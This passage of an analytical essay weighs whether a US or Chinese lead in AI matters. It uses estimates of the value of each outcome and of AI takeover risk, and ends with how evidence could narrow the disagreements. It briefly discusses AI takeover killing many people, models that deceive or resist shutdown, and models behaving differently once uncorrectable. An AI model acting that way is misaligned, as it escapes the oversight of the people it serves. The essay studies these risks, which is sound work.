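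On this view, what most Americans or most Chinese people believe matters much less than whether a thoughtful minority exists and can buy what it needs. That could strongly favour the United States, because a ruling party that plans the use of space need not sell any of it to that minority. It could also favour neither country. Greenblatt prefers human control to AI control partly because he expects thoughtful humans to reach similar moral conclusions after enough reflection. If they do, thoughtful Americans and thoughtful Chinese people should also agree, and the countries would differ only in how much power such people have.

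*Liberalism Forever* (2026) criticises writing about the long-run future for paying too little attention to institutions, and suggests that choosing good ones may matter more than imagining the best final state. Much of that writing describes a path to the best futures so narrow that small mistakes ruin everything. If that is right, both countries probably miss the path, both values of V are tiny, and which country leads hardly matters on a scale from 0 to 1. If institutions can notice and correct mistakes, the path is wider, and a country that lets people criticise its rulers has a much better chance of following it.

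A person who cares mainly about people alive today would use very different values in the formula. Almost everyone could be rich in either future, which narrows the gap in V. A also falls, because Greenblatt has guessed that an AI takeover would kill about half of the people then living, on average. His 10–30% measures the value of what AIs would do with the universe, and most of that value would not benefit the people killed.

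Time horizons change d in a similar way. Suppose one country controls the world for twenty years and then loses its advantage, and that each year is equally good before discounting. Those twenty years contain 64% of all future value for someone who discounts the future at 5% a year, 18% for someone who discounts it at 1%, and almost none for someone who counts all years equally over billions of years. The first person would call the lead decisive and the last would call it negligible, even though they expect the same events.

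A long horizon can also erase differences between political systems. In the discussion about persuading a Chinese citizen, a participant from Hong Kong who lives in Britain calculated that a system with a 99% chance of surviving each period has less than a 1% chance of surviving 459 of them. Without lock-in, American democracy and CCP rule would both eventually end, and what followed might have little to do with who led in the 2020s. Leadership therefore matters much over the very long run only if there is lock-in, but it can matter over fifty years without it.

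A few years' difference in timing can change the estimate. A commenter under *China won't win the AI race but would it be much worse* thought that superintelligence obedient to the CCP might be no worse than one nationalised by the present US administration, but expected the next administration to be better. On that view, V for the United States depends on whether the decisive moment comes before or after January 2029. Greenblatt estimates that a year's delay would lose only about one part in ten billion of the resources humanity could eventually reach, so by his moral standard, waiting for a better government would sacrifice almost nothing, provided everyone else waited too.

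### Who is making the estimates

Every judgement in the comparison table first appeared in English, and most came from people who live or work in the United States. A citizen of an American ally wrote the June 2026 essay. This writer would probably be happier with an American win but understood why much of the world would disagree, and cited a Gallup poll in which both countries had negative net approval worldwide.

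In *Why is it worse for x risk for China to win*, one participant listed respectable arguments for an American lead and then some less respectable motives. People may just want their own nation to be ahead, and some may even feel, without noticing, that if the world has to end, it would be better for their own country to end it. Another participant admitted that the order of his reasons for favouring the United States could easily change within six months.

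These motives could make estimates of V differ even if everyone is honest. Americans can easily picture what they would lose under the CCP, but they may find it harder to picture how an Indonesian or an Iraqi would feel about permanent American control. People outside both countries have less reason to favour either, which might explain why several of them have been among those more doubtful that it matters much who leads.

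Censorship also creates an imbalance. In *What are the arguments that support China building AGI*, a forum discussion, one person suggested that China might be the better steward of global safety. Another asked whether someone living in China could safely post the opposite view on a Chinese forum. They probably couldn't, so published opinion leaves out Chinese citizens who would prefer an American lead. It may also leave out thoughtful Chinese arguments for a Chinese lead, since few people trust a conclusion that its author wasn't free to reject. Americans' freedom to argue for China is some evidence that V is higher for the United States, at least for anyone who thinks moral progress depends on open argument.

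Some of the estimates match the financial interests of the people who made them. Andreessen, Anthropic and Aschenbrenner, who all stand to gain from a large American effort in AI, strongly want the United States to lead, while Huang, who would like to sell chips to both countries, says it makes no difference. The people with the least obvious stake, such as McCluskey, OscarD and Dai, are mostly in between. The opinions may have come before the investments, though.

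### Which disagreements evidence could reduce

Evidence could help most in estimating d. Epoch AI and CAISI already measure the gap between American and Chinese models, and their measurements should show whether it widens or stays small as AI takes over more of the work of improving AI. Graylin's position would be hard to defend if the gap widened from eight months to two years with no change in export controls, and Aschenbrenner's would be hard to defend if Chinese developers kept up despite having far fewer chips. Researchers could also record how long armies take to put new models to use. But the best evidence that a lead can become decisive would come only after one had.

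The level of m depends on alignment research, which may not settle it in time. The difference in m between the two countries should be easier to study. Evaluators could give American and Chinese models the same tests for deception and resistance to shutdown, instead of relying on tests of whether they refuse dangerous requests. It would be even more useful to know what a company does after finding that a profitable model is misaligned. American companies have begun to publish reports of such incidents, which outsiders can use to judge them. Similar reports from Chinese companies would test the June essay's argument better than any party statement about brakes.

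Experiments could also help with A, because Davidson's argument depends on whether AIs trained mostly to succeed at tasks keep the decent values they learned elsewhere. Researchers can test that on smaller models, but they can't easily test what an AI would do after seizing power, since a model may behave differently once nobody can correct it.

V is the hardest to learn about because no past ruler, whether dictator or democrat, could do without soldiers, workers and tax collectors. Some evidence will still arrive before any superintelligence is built. V for the United States should rise if Congress and the courts gain real authority over AI companies, and fall if a president uses AI to escape oversight by Congress and the courts. V for China should be higher if it lets independent scientists criticise its largest AI project than if it jails them.
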